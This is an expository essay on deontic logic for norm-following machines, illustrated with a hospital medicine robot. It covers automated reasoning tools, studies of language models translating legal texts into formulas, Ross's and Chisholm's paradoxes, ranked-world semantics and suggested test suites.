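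The team works in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that can call other programs to find proofs or counterexamples. Their test case comes from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it processes the data unlawfully, it must erase them. If it processes them lawfully, a contract obliges it to keep them. In the test case, the company has processed some data unlawfully.

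In SDL these statements are inconsistent, so everything follows from them, including an obligation to "kill the boss". In a logic of conditional obligation by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, they are consistent and imply that the company must erase the data. Simple-minded output, the most basic operation of input/output logic, also yields this obligation. Two provers confirmed it within milliseconds, and a program called Nitpick found counterexamples to two further conclusions that the team did not want. This version of input/output logic was an approximation, because a conclusion could be derived from only three facts at a time.

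The method can also find mistakes in long-studied arguments. Benzmüller and colleagues report that one of their provers found an unnoticed inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023) extends the approach to a logic in which O(q | p), "given p, q is obligatory", is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. Users can also vary the assumptions about how worlds are ranked, which produces different logics.

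Benzmüller and colleagues believe the search for a single best deontic logic will remain open for a long time, and they offer the workbench as a way to choose one for each application. But they could count SDL's answer as a failure only because they already knew the company should erase the data and nobody should kill the boss. Where people disagree about the right answer, the workbench can show that two logics differ, but not which is correct.

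### Letting a language model write the formulas

Writing the formulas is the slowest part of the procedure. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages of law a day. Experts also disagree. In an experiment the paper describes, three experienced coders independently formalized the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. No rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a vocabulary, 26% to 53% matched in meaning. A language model's error rate therefore partly measures how far it disagrees with one particular expert.

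Horner and colleagues asked eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to turn the complaint-handling provisions of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible rules, whose conclusions can be withdrawn when a stronger rule applies. The prompt contained step-by-step instructions and three worked examples. They compared the output of several models with an expert version of 52 rules, counting a match only if both the conditions and the conclusion agreed in meaning.

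| Model and method | Rules written | Rules matched | Expert rules without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 20 |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, best result after extra training | 45 | 36 | 16 |

No method matched more than 36 of the expert's rules, but some unmatched machine rules were still reasonable. For example, the text gives certain rights to consumers who ask for urgent treatment, and some models wrote rules for them that the expert version lacks.

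Other differences were real errors. Under one clause, a supplier may close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. One output listed these permissions but omitted the general ban on closing complaints. In a system that allows whatever is not forbidden, the supplier could then close any complaint. Models also wrote "and" where the law has "or", added unnecessary conditions and invented others. With an early prompt, one model turned the permission to close a complaint into a duty. This error disappeared in later versions, and the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly in the comparison with the expert's rules.

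Confusion between permission and obligation was much more common in *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026), which used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to formalize 443 rules from the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology. The model sorted 86.9% of the rules correctly into obligations, permissions and prohibitions, but it classified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. Ordinary software then turns the formulas into checks on the institute's records. One rule allows students to live off campus from their second semester. If the model classified it as an obligation, the software would report every student who stayed on campus.

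The same model did far worse on 200 clauses from leases. It scored 0.038 for recognizing permissions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Leases often grant permission with the phrase "shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation.

The system also had trouble with exceptions and long sentences. A rule such as "the Registrar may waive the prerequisite in cases of documented hardship" needs to override another rule. The system marks the override in a note but has no reasoner that applies it. The model produced no well-formed formula for 92 of the 443 rules, mostly because the sentences were long or had many parts. The system translates these rules directly into checks on the records, so a prover has no deontic formula to work with.

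A wrong formula can be harder to notice than a missing one. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model from January 2024 that translated four legal statements into code. People accepted all four translations, although three were wrong. One check was vacuously true, so it tested nothing. Another, which concerned a satellite and the International Space Station, measured distance along the ground and ignored altitude, so an object 400 kilometres directly above another would count as zero metres away. The model also left out time limits unless someone explicitly asked for them.

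Four statements are too few to estimate an error rate, and newer models will probably translate better, according to the paper. Translations in the other two studies would probably improve too, since stronger models are now available. *DeonticBench* (2026) can be used to measure such progress. It gives eleven models questions about statutes and policies and has them either reason directly or translate the problem into Prolog, a logic programming language. It also supplies a reference program for every question, so a researcher can see where a translation went wrong.

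A hospital that uses a model for this work can test each formula on cases with known answers, which should include cases where the robot breaks the rule. For norm 4, an engineer could describe a patient who asks for privacy and a robot that enters anyway. If the check reports no violation, the formula is wrong, even if it seems to match the English.

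## Testing for unwanted consequences such as Ross's paradox

Engineers can translate a code correctly and still get consequences that nobody at the hospital wants. The best-known example uses only norm 1 and a little logic. Let d again stand for "the robot delivers the dose", and let b stand for "the robot throws the dose away".

1. d → (d ∨ b), a theorem of propositional logic.
2. O(d → (d ∨ b)), from line 1 by necessitation.
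3. O(d → (d ∨ b)) → (O(d) → O(d ∨ b)), an instance of axiom K.
4. O(d) → O(d ∨ b), from lines 2 and 3.
5. O(d), norm 1.
6. O(d ∨ b), from lines 4 and 5.

The robot ought to deliver the dose or throw it away. Lines 1 to 4 apply inheritance once, and they remain valid if b stands for "the robot sets fire to the ward". The derivation doesn't use axiom D, so a builder who gives up only D can still derive line 6.

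The jurist Alf Ross posed the puzzle in 1941 to argue against the idea that orders have a logic. Jörg Hansen describes the method Ross was attacking in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*. One describes the situation in which an order has been obeyed, derives a second description from the first, and turns the second back into an order. This method turns "Post the letter!" into "Post the letter or burn it!" Researchers who write norms as logic programs were still working on the puzzle in 2025.

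### When the derived duty does harm

Someone who burns the letter disobeys the original order but satisfies the derived one. Hansen points out that any behaviour, even the worst, satisfies infinitely many derived orders in this way.

Whether this matters for a robot depends on its planner, the component that chooses a course of action. Suppose the reasoner passes each derived obligation to the planner as a separate goal, and the planner starts with O(d ∨ b). The patient is two floors up and the waste bin is next to the charging station. Throwing the dose away is the quickest way to make d ∨ b true, so the robot does that and has no dose left to deliver when the planner gets to O(d).

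A planner that must satisfy all the obligations together cannot make this mistake, because d and d ∨ b are both true exactly when d is true. If the engineers have also entered the fact that nobody can both deliver a dose and throw it away, the reasoner can derive F(b).

A compliance monitor could fail in the same way as the first planner. If it counts satisfied obligations, it will give the robot at the bin a score of one out of two, and the score will rise as the reasoner derives more disjunctions.

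For this robot, the corresponding inference from "and" is more dangerous. Suppose the hospital merges its first two norms into "deliver the dose and record it", O(d ∧ r). Inheritance gives O(r). If the patient's door is locked, a planner that acts on O(r) alone will record a dose that nobody received. Weinberger raised this kind of objection using someone who ought to leave the window closed and play the piano. It hardly follows that they ought to play the piano, since playing with the window open may be forbidden.

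### The Good Samaritan and the fallen patient

In another puzzle about inheritance, which Arthur Prior published in 1958, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If one writes this as O(Jones helps Smith ∧ Smith has been robbed), inheritance implies that Smith ought to have been robbed.

The hospital could make the same mistake with the norm "Call a nurse to a patient who has fallen". If an engineer writes the norm as O(c ∧ f), where c is the call and f is the fall, the reasoner derives O(f). If nobody had fallen, the planner would have to make someone fall to meet this obligation. Satisfying all obligations together doesn't prevent this, because the fall is already part of the original goal.

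Some philosophers therefore attribute the problem to how the rule is translated into logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Castañeda and Tomberlin's view that the puzzle is about conditional obligation. On that view, the engineer should write O(c | f), "given a fall, a call is obligatory", which treats the fall as a circumstance rather than a goal. This is good advice, but it does not solve a variant by Åqvist. Suppose that once a patient falls, the night nurse ought to know that the patient has fallen. One can only know what is true, so her knowing entails the fall, and inheritance makes the fall obligatory again.

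Prior found a related problem in 1954. Since d (the robot delivers) entails "if not d, then q" for any q, O(d) yields O(¬d → q). If this formula is read as a conditional duty, a robot that fails to deliver ought to do anything, including falsify the record. Von Wright introduced the separate notation O(q | p) in response, and Chisholm's paradox later raised further problems with conditional duties.

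### Free-choice permission

With permissions, people tend to infer more than the logic allows. If a notice reads "The robot may take the passenger lift or the goods lift", staff will conclude that it may take either one. Let l mean that the robot takes the passenger lift and m that it takes the goods lift. In SDL, P(l ∨ m) is true if the robot takes at least one of the lifts in some ideal world, but it might take only the passenger lift in every such world. Neither P(l) nor P(m) follows, so a robot limited to provably permitted actions would take neither lift.

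Fixing this with a rule that derives both P(p) and P(q) from P(p ∨ q) would make permission to take the lift imply permission to open the morphine cabinet. Inheritance already derives P(p ∨ q) from P(p), and the new rule would then give P(q). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, everything would be permitted if anything were, and nothing would be obligatory. Entering P(l) and P(m) separately is safer and matches the notice's intended meaning.

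Ross's result probably seems odd partly because people read "or" in an instruction as offering a choice. A nurse who reads "deliver the dose or throw it away" will think either is permitted. But SDL never derives P(b), permission to throw the dose away, from O(d ∨ b), the obligation to deliver it or throw it away. Software that translates derived obligations into English for the staff could therefore mislead them even if the planner is sound.

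### Keeping inheritance

Many logicians think nothing is wrong with Ross's inference. Føllesdal and Hilpinen find it no more paradoxical than the fact that p ∨ q follows from p. "The robot delivered the dose or threw it away" is true whenever the robot delivered, but nobody who saw the delivery would report it like that, because listeners would assume the speaker didn't know which had happened. A pragmatic defence of the inference appeals to this convention of conversation. Von Wright called the result "odd" and later "not in the least paradoxical". Osherson and Weinstein (2014), in *Deontic modality based on preference*, use the inference to illustrate how unstable intuitions about deontic logic are.

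Hansen suggests that agreement about the meaning of O might reduce the need for new axioms. One candidate is Kanger's definition, on which p is obligatory if it is necessary for meeting all the demands. A robot that neither delivers the dose nor throws it away has not met all the demands, because it has not delivered the dose. O(d ∨ b) is therefore true, and it is harmless. O(r) is also harmless, because recording the dose is necessary but not sufficient for obeying "deliver and record".

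The drawback of this reading is that an obligation no longer guides action by itself. It is only one of several necessary conditions, and meeting it alone may achieve nothing. A builder who keeps inheritance has to give the planner either all of the conditions or only the norms that the hospital entered.

### Dropping inheritance

Logicians who reject inheritance often use neighbourhood semantics. The modeller gives each world a list of obligatory propositions, and O(p) is true at that world if p is on its list. The list can include d without including d ∨ b. The only remaining rule is that logically equivalent sentences have the same status.

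A logic without inheritance has to give up necessitation or K. Without K, the robot can no longer derive O(r) from O(d) and O(d → r). Dropping inheritance also removes a rule that hospitals implicitly rely on. In SDL, if entering a room is forbidden, so is entering it with flowers, by inheritance applied to prohibitions. Hansen remarks that without this rule, people who know that stealing is forbidden may wonder whether readers of Proust are permitted to steal.

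Ross's own example has the same problem. By the usual definition of permission, denying O(d ∨ b) amounts to asserting P(¬d ∧ ¬b), which permits the robot to avoid both delivering the dose and throwing it away. It could leave the dose in its drawer, even though O(d) requires it to deliver the dose. For a machine that acts on permissions, this seems worse than the original paradox.

Sven Danielsson proposed a partial restriction, under which one may pass from O(p ∧ q) to O(p) only if q can be either true or false while p is false. This blocks the direct derivation of O(d ∨ b), but Hansen shows that any unrelated duty makes O(d ∨ b) derivable again. Suppose the robot must also charge its battery, e. The two duties combine into O(d ∧ e). Since d is equivalent to (d ∨ b) ∧ (d ∨ ¬b), this becomes O((d ∨ b) ∧ ((d ∨ ¬b) ∧ e)). If the robot leaves the dose in the drawer, d ∨ b is false, and the second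 part is true or false depending on whether the robot charges. The restricted rule therefore yields O(d ∨ b).

### The wedding invitation

A different objection to inheritance comes from moral theory. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman imagines being invited to a former girlfriend's wedding. His best option is to accept and behave, his worst is to accept and misbehave, and declining falls in between. He could easily behave, but if he accepted, he would in fact misbehave.

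Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he can perform. Actualists compare what would actually happen if he accepted with what would happen if he declined, and deny that he ought to accept. Timmerman and Cohen attribute to them the stronger verdict that he is obliged to decline. But actualists agree that he ought to *accept and behave*, because doing both would have the best result. They therefore affirm O(accept ∧ behave) and deny O(accept), which inheritance rules out.

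Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, shows that standard act consequentialism, which judges an act by what would happen if one performed it, has the same implication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Harold Zellner noticed the conflict in 1972 and concluded that the utilitarian principle should be rejected.

SDL rules out the actualists' combination of answers, though it doesn't determine whether Zimmerman should accept. If logic should be neutral between serious ethical theories, this counts against SDL even if actualism is false. Nair rejects the demand for neutrality. He regards logic as a very abstract theory of reality, and thinks moral arguments can count against it just as logical arguments can count against moral theories. But he considers the wedding case too contested to refute SDL.

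He also describes a defence of a restricted form of inheritance, which originates with Holly Smith. If Zimmerman would carry out an intention, formed now, to accept and behave, then his future misbehaviour is under his control and does not excuse him from accepting, so he ought to accept. If he would not carry it out, he cannot now bring it about that he accepts and behaves, and he has no obligation to do both. Either way, he does not have a duty to do both without also having a duty to accept.

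The hospital could face a similar case. Suppose the night ward asks the robot to take over its round, but judging by the robot's logs, it would abandon the round as soon as the day ward called. If the code contains O(accept ∧ finish), O(accept) follows in SDL regardless of the logs. An actualist would want the robot to check the logs before concluding that it ought to accept.

### Ranking actions by preference

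Sven Ove Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, traces these paradoxes to the idea that an obligation is whatever holds in all ideal worlds. Inheritance is valid in any logic that keeps this idea. He proposes ranking actions directly, on the principle that whatever is at least as good as something permitted is also permitted. For obligations, this means that if you ought to do p, and failing to do q is no better than failing to do p, you ought to do q. For example, if you ought to work hard, and being drunk is worse than not working hard, you ought not to be drunk.

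He rejects the simpler rule that anything better than an obligatory act is obligatory. Returning a borrowed car washed and with a full tank is better than just returning it, but nobody is obliged to wash it or fill the tank.

The proposal amounts to drawing a line through the ranking and forbidding everything below it. For the robot, the ranking might look like this, from best to worst:

| Action | Status |
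|---|---|
| Deliver the dose | obligatory |
| Leave the dose in the drawer | permitted |
| Fail to deliver, in whatever way | forbidden |
| Throw the dose away | forbidden |

Delivery is obligatory because failing to deliver is below the line. "Deliver or throw away" is not obligatory, because the only way to violate it is to leave the dose in the drawer, which is above the line. But permitting the dose to be left in the drawer is the drawback described earlier. If the hospital raises the line to forbid this, O(d ∨ b) becomes true again.

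Hansson proves which features of a ranking produce which rules. Inheritance holds only if a less specific action always ranks at least as high as a more specific one. "Give the patient a drug" would then have to rank at least as high as "give the patient the right drug", which is hard to believe. A more plausible condition is that "p or q" always ranks between p and q. Under this condition, two separate duties combine into a duty to do both. A duty to deliver and record implies at least one of the two separate duties, but not necessarily the duty to record. Nair shows that such a ranking can make it obligatory to accept and behave without making it obligatory to accept.

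The proposal is unfinished. Hansson wants to derive the ranking of actions from a ranking of worlds. Comparing actions only by their best possible outcomes brings inheritance back, and comparing them only by their worst makes contradictions obligatory. Some methods that consider both do better, but he admits that the resulting rules are too complex to grasp easily. The proposal also doesn't guarantee axiom D, since a line set high enough forbids both an act and its omission.

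### A short test suite

An engineer can check a finished system for these problems with six tests. The engineer should run them on the reasoner alone and then on the whole robot in simulation, because a formula that is harmless in the reasoner may cause harm once it reaches the planner.

| Input | Expected output | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| O(d), with the bin nearby and the patient far away | The robot delivers the dose | The planner pursues derived obligations one at a time |
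| O(d), and the question whether the robot may leave the dose in the drawer | No | The logic lacks inheritance, so a ban doesn't cover every way of breaking it |
| O(d ∧ r), with the patient's door locked | No entry in the record | The planner pursues half of a combined duty |
| "Call a nurse to a patient who has fallen", when nobody has fallen | No action and no O(f) | The engineer put the fall inside the obligation |
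| "The robot may take the passenger lift or the goods lift" | It may take either, but may not open a cabinet that the code forbids it to open | If it waits, the permission is too weak; if it opens the cabinet, somebody added the free-choice rule |
| O(accept ∧ finish), with logs predicting that the robot won't finish | The answer that the hospital chose in advance | The logic has settled a moral question for the hospital |

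## Encoding what to do after a duty is broken

None of those six tests begins with a robot that has already broken a rule. Norm 3, "if you do not deliver the dose, do not record it as given", applies only in that situation. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that applies only when somebody has broken another obligation. Rules about apologies, fines and compensation have the same form.

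Roderick Chisholm's *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) introduced the standard example, which the medicine robot matches line by line:

| Chisholm's example | The robot |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | The robot ought to deliver the dose. |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | It ought to be that if it delivers the dose, it records it as given. |
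| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | If it does not deliver the dose, it ought not to record it as given. |
| He does not go. | It does not deliver the dose. |

All four sentences can be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats consistency and independence as the two conditions a formalization has to meet.

### Four ways to write the conditionals

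Let d again stand for "the robot delivers the dose" and r for "the robot records it as given". The first sentence is O(d) and the last is ¬d. For each of the two conditionals, the engineer can put O around the whole conditional or only its second half, which gives four combinations in SDL.

| Norm 2 | Norm 3 | Defect | Verdict on recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(d → r) | ¬d → O(¬r) | The set is inconsistent | Both O(r) and O(¬r) |
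| d → O(r) | ¬d → O(¬r) | Norm 2 follows from ¬d | O(¬r) |
| O(d → r) | O(¬d → ¬r) | Norm 3 follows from O(d) | O(r) |
| d → O(r) | O(¬d → ¬r) | Both norms are redundant | None |

In the first row, O(d) and O(d → r) give O(r) by axiom K, while ¬d and ¬d → O(¬r) give O(¬r). Axiom D rules out having both.

The second row fails because an ordinary conditional is true whenever its first half is false. Once the robot has failed to deliver, d → O(r) is automatically true, and so is "if the robot delivers, it ought to open the morphine cabinet". The third row has the problem Prior raised in 1954. O(d) already implies norm 3, and it also implies the opposite rule, O(¬d → r).

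The last column will matter more to the hospital. The third encoding requires a false entry, and the fourth gives no instruction about the record. The second gives the right answer, but together with norm 1 it also yields O(d ∧ ¬r), an obligation to deliver the dose and leave no record of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls this kind of result a "pragmatic oddity" and gives the example of an obligation to keep a promise and apologise for not keeping it. On a ward, an unrecorded dose is dangerous because the next nurse may give another.

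Dropping axiom D would make the first row consistent, but the robot would still have contrary duties about the record. The remaining axioms imply that a robot with contrary duties is obligated to do everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deontic logicians now almost all agree that no combination of a one-place O and the ordinary conditional can represent Chisholm's third sentence.

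### Ranking the four outcomes

In *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot attribute the problem to SDL's sorting of worlds into only ideal and non-ideal. Norm 3 compares two non-ideal outcomes. The robot has failed in both, but an accurate blank is better than a false entry.

Bengt Hansson (not Sven Ove Hansson, who ranks actions) and David Lewis therefore rank worlds from better to worse. They give O(q | p) the meaning mentioned in connection with LogiKEy, that q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. In symbols, this is best(‖p‖) ⊆ ‖q‖, where ‖p‖ is the set of worlds where p is true. The unconditional O(q) means that q holds in the best worlds of all.

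A ranking of the robot's four outcomes might look like this:

| Rank | Delivers? | Records? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes |

Xavier Parent ranks the same outcomes best and worst in Jones's case in a chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2021). The ranking only has to reproduce the norms here, and whether such a ranking must also measure goodness is a separate question.

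To find the obligations in a context, one discards the outcomes that the context excludes and looks at the best one left:

| Context | Best outcome left | Obligatory |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | d, r |
| d | 1 | d, r |
| ¬d | 3 | ¬d, ¬r |
| r | 1 | d, r |
| ¬r | 2 | d, ¬r |

Any other selection of outcomes works the same way. For example, if outcome 1 is excluded and outcome 2 is not, the robot ought to deliver and leave the record blank.

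The model makes O(d), O(r | d) and O(¬r | ¬d) true, and ¬d is also true if the actual world is outcome 3 or 4, so the four sentences are consistent. They are also independent, because each can be false while the other three are true. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 in the ranking makes only O(r | d) false, swapping 3 and 4 makes only O(¬r | ¬d) false, and moving 3 and 4 to the top makes only O(d) false. If the ranking is unchanged and the actual world is outcome 1, only ¬d is false.

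The norms require outcome 1 to be at the top and outcome 3 to be above outcome 4, but they don't determine where outcome 2 belongs. Its position matters if the record system goes offline and the robot cannot make an entry. Under this ranking, the robot ought to deliver the dose anyway. If the engineer moves outcome 2 below outcome 3, the robot ought to withhold it. The hospital should decide where to rank outcome 2 so that the engineer doesn't set this policy unintentionally.

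If an engineer refuses to compare outcomes 2 and 3, the word "best" becomes ambiguous. Parent distinguishes maximal worlds, which no other world is better than, from optimal worlds, which are at least as good as every other. If "best" means maximal, both outcomes are best when the system is offline, and no obligation about delivery follows. If it means optimal, neither outcome is best, so the set of best worlds is empty and, as in SDL without seriality, the robot ought both to deliver and to withhold. The two definitions agree whenever the ranking compares every pair of worlds.

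### Which inference fails

Chisholm's example contains two inferences that produce an unconditional duty. Factual detachment derives O(q) from O(q | p) and the fact p. Deontic detachment derives O(q) from O(q | p) and O(p).

Deontic detachment is valid under the best-worlds definition. If d holds in all the best worlds, these are also the best worlds where d holds, so given O(r | d), r holds in them too. Factual detachment fails. If the actual world is outcome 3, ¬d and O(¬r | ¬d) are both true, but O(¬r) is false because the robot makes the entry in outcome 1.

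A robot that has missed its delivery therefore derives both O(d), that it ought to deliver the dose, and O(r), that it ought to make the entry. If the patient has left for surgery, it can no longer deliver the dose, but it can still make the entry. *Testing LaTeX* (2022), an article on the paradox posted under a placeholder title, raises the same objection about Jones, who on this account ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming even though he is not. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, describe two kinds of conditional operator in the literature and conclude that each captures only part of what "ought" means.

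The builder could instead have the robot compute what is obligatory given ¬d. The result correctly includes ¬r, but it also includes ¬d, because the best worlds where the robot does not deliver are all worlds where it does not deliver. In general, O(p | p) is valid for any p that can be true. Suppose the dose is due at nine and the robot has not yet delivered it at five to nine. If the robot used every current fact as a condition, it would conclude that it ought not to deliver.

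The condition should therefore contain only facts that nobody can now change. The underlying idea, as Mott puts it in *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973), is that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from this one. Prakken and Sergot make this precise by adding an operator □, where □p means that p is true in every world still accessible. From □p and O(q | p), we can derive O(q). Once the deadline has passed, only outcomes 3 and 4 are accessible, so O(¬r) follows.

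O(d) becomes false at the same moment, and O(¬d) becomes true, so the robot has no unmet duty that it could report. Defenders of the best-worlds approach have dismissed O(p | p) as a harmless borderline case, but *Detachment in Normative Systems* objects that it makes violations harder to represent.

Three situations show what is missing. They follow *Testing LaTeX*, with the robot in place of Jones:

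| Situation | Norm 1 | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has not delivered yet, but still can | applies | obligatory after delivery |
| A power cut made delivery impossible | no longer applies | forbidden |
| The robot neglected the delivery and it is now too late | applies, and the robot has broken it | forbidden |

A builder can model the first two situations by changing which outcomes are accessible. The third needs both O(d), which depends on all four outcomes, and O(¬r), which depends on the bottom two.

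### A second test: the gentle murderer

In 1984 James Forrester published a shorter puzzle with three premises: Smith ought not to murder Jones; if Smith does murder Jones, he ought to murder him gently; and Smith murders Jones.

The robot's version could be "Do not throw medicine away. If you do, use the sealed bin." Let b stand for "the robot throws the dose away" and s for "the robot throws it away in the sealed bin". In SDL the derivation is short:

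1. b, the fact.
2. b → O(s), the second norm.
3. O(s), from lines 1 and 2.
4. O(b), from line 3 by inheritance, since s entails b.

The robot ought to throw the dose away, but the first norm is O(¬b), so axiom D makes the set inconsistent. Giving up inheritance would block line 4, but it would also bring back the problem already described for prohibitions. Prakken and Sergot want a ban on killing to cover strangling, and that inference depends on inheritance.

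A ranking handles the case without difficulty. Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu, in *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, derive one from a short list of criteria, each weaker than the one before. For the robot, the list would be:

1. The robot does not throw the dose away.
2. The robot does not throw the dose away, or it uses the sealed bin.

Worlds that meet both criteria rank first, worlds that meet only the second rank next, and the rest rank last. After a breach, one looks for the best worlds still available. If the robot has already used an open bin, none of the remaining worlds meets either criterion, so they all tie and the two criteria give no further guidance. A hospital that wants the robot to report the loss therefore has to add a third criterion.

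Ranking leaves a less obvious gap. Suppose the hospital also forbids the robot to photograph patients. That duty holds in the best worlds overall, but the ranking does not guarantee that it holds in the best worlds where the robot has thrown a dose away. Prakken and Sergot illustrate this with a code that forbids offering cigarettes but also says that whoever kills should first offer the victim one. The Hansson-Lewis logics treat the two rules as consistent, because only one of them concerns the context of killing.

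Parent discusses a rule called rational monotony, which carries duties into a narrower context. If q is permitted given p, everything obligatory given p remains obligatory given p ∧ q. The rule holds if the ranking is transitive and compares every pair of worlds. It does not cover breaches, because they are forbidden. Prakken and Sergot conclude that the usual devices for defining models are not enough, and they sketch an extension that assumes by default that unrelated duties survive. Without something like this, an engineer should recheck every norm in each context where another is broken.

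### Dating the duties

Another remedy attaches a time to each obligation. Until nine o'clock the robot ought to deliver the dose and then record it, but after nine it ought not to record the dose. The two obligations about recording never apply at the same time, so they cannot conflict.

This suits norms with deadlines, but some contrary-to-duty rules have none. Prakken and Sergot give the regulations of a holiday cottage:

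1. There must be no dog.
2. If there is no dog, there must be no warning sign.
3. If there is a dog, there must be a warning sign.
4. There is a dog.

These sentences have the same form as Chisholm's, but they describe conditions at a single moment and mention no action. The ban on dogs and the requirement for a sign both apply for as long as the dog is there. A hospital might likewise forbid opioids in the robot's drawer and require a warning label on any drawer that contains them.

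The duties in Forrester's case are similarly hard to separate by assigning them different times, because killing someone and killing him gently happen at once. A builder who relies on deadlines should therefore check whether every contrary-to-duty norm in the code has a deadline.

### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones use two kinds of derived obligation. An earlier version of their logic gave Benzmüller and colleagues the right answer about unlawfully processed data. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, O(q | p) means that in any context where p is fixed, q is obligatory if it is possible. A fact can be fixed in a weaker or a stronger sense:

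- It is *actually fixed* if it cannot change, given what the agents have decided to do.
- It is *necessarily fixed* if it could not have changed whatever they had decided.

Given O(q | p), we can derive that q is actually obligatory if p is actually fixed, and ideally obligatory if p is necessarily fixed. In both cases, q and ¬q must each still be possible in the corresponding sense.

Suppose the robot has decided to skip a delivery that it could have made, and the record is still blank. Non-delivery is actually fixed, so the robot is actually obliged not to make the entry. It is also ideally obliged to deliver the dose and record it. The two duties don't contradict each other because they involve different operators. Since the ideal duty remains, the logic still represents the skipped delivery as a violation. The logic also applies to timeless cases and avoids the pragmatic oddity. Carmo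 and Jones include all three features among their requirements for any solution.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. The robot cannot follow both kinds, since it cannot make the entry and also leave the record blank. If it follows its actual obligations, it can escape a duty by deciding to ignore it. If its scheduler marked the nine o'clock delivery as "skipped" at half past eight, the robot would no longer have a reason to make the delivery, even though there was still time. The builder would have to prevent the robot's plans from counting as fixed facts.

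Carmo and Jones' logic has also needed several repairs. It is defined by conditions, labelled 5(a), 5(b) and so on, on what is obligatory in a given context. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2017) showed that condition 5(e) conflicts with the others. The latest version appears in *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022).

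In April 2026, Kjos-Hanssen's *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* proved that this revision still has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose a student who gets an A or a B ought to get the A, and a student who gets a C or a D ought to get the C. It follows that a student who gets a B, C or D ought to get the C. The proof uses three conditions:

- **5(b):** whether something is obligatory in a context depends only on which outcomes within that context satisfy it.
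- **5(e):** what is obligatory in a context remains obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.
- **5(f):** what is obligatory in two contexts is obligatory in the context that combines them.

The robot's norms are enough to reproduce the argument:

1. If the robot delivers, it ought to make the entry. If it does not deliver, it ought not to. These are norms 2 and 3.
2. In both contexts, then, the record ought to be accurate, by 5(b).
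3. The record therefore ought to be accurate whatever the robot does, by 5(f).
4. Now the record system goes offline. An accurate record is still possible, so it is still obligatory, by 5(e).
5. With no entry, the record is accurate only if the patient has not had the dose. By 5(b), the robot ought to withhold it.

The hospital had not specified what to do when the system is offline, but the logic now implies an answer. This creates a conflict, because under 5(e) norm 1 still applies when the system is offline, and delivery is still possible. In the ranked semantics, step 4 is invalid because outcome 1, the best, is no longer available, and the next best is to deliver without an entry.

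Kjos-Hanssen verified these results in the proof assistant Lean and classified every finite model of the strongest 1997 version. Apart from two trivial kinds, each model has exactly one forbidden world, and the only obligation is to avoid it. That version cannot represent the medicine robot, because the robot breaks norm 1 in two of its four outcomes. The classification does not extend to the 2022 revision, so a builder who likes the distinction between ideal and actual duties can still use the revision, but should test it on contexts that rule out the best outcome and leave several others.

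### Letting the facts take priority

A third remedy makes detachment defeasible, so that a conclusion stands only until contrary information arrives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logic of this kind that Daniel Bonevac proposed in 1998. From O(d) and norm 2, the robot provisionally concludes O(r). When it learns ¬d, norm 3 supports O(¬r). Bonevac gives factual detachment priority over deontic detachment, so the robot drops O(r) and leaves the record blank.

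Letting the contrary-to-duty rule block the original duty gives the right action with little machinery, and rule-based software can implement such priorities easily. But Prakken and Sergot object that this approach risks treating a broken duty like one that never applied. In their example, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Cottages by the sea are allowed fences. Someone who puts up a white fence by the sea has done nothing wrong, because the exception cancels the ban, but someone who puts one up inland has obeyed only the colour rule and still owes a fine for having a fence.

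The medicine robot needs the same distinction between defeated and violated duties. If a doctor cancels the prescription, norm 1 no longer applies and the robot has nothing to report, but if the robot fails to deliver a prescribed dose, it has broken norm 1. The correct record is blank in both cases, so checking only the record cannot show whether the software distinguishes them. Bonevac's logic can still represent the missed delivery because it keeps O(d) as a premise, but it no longer yields the derived duty O(r). The encyclopedia counts this as a fault because it regards O(r) as violated rather than defeated.

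### Whether the system must keep a record of the breach

The best-worlds definition is enough for a robot that only has to choose its next action, provided the robot considers only outcomes it can still reach. Norm 1 disappears after the deadline, but by then the robot can no longer obey it. The engineer has to decide when a failure becomes final, which is usually at a deadline.

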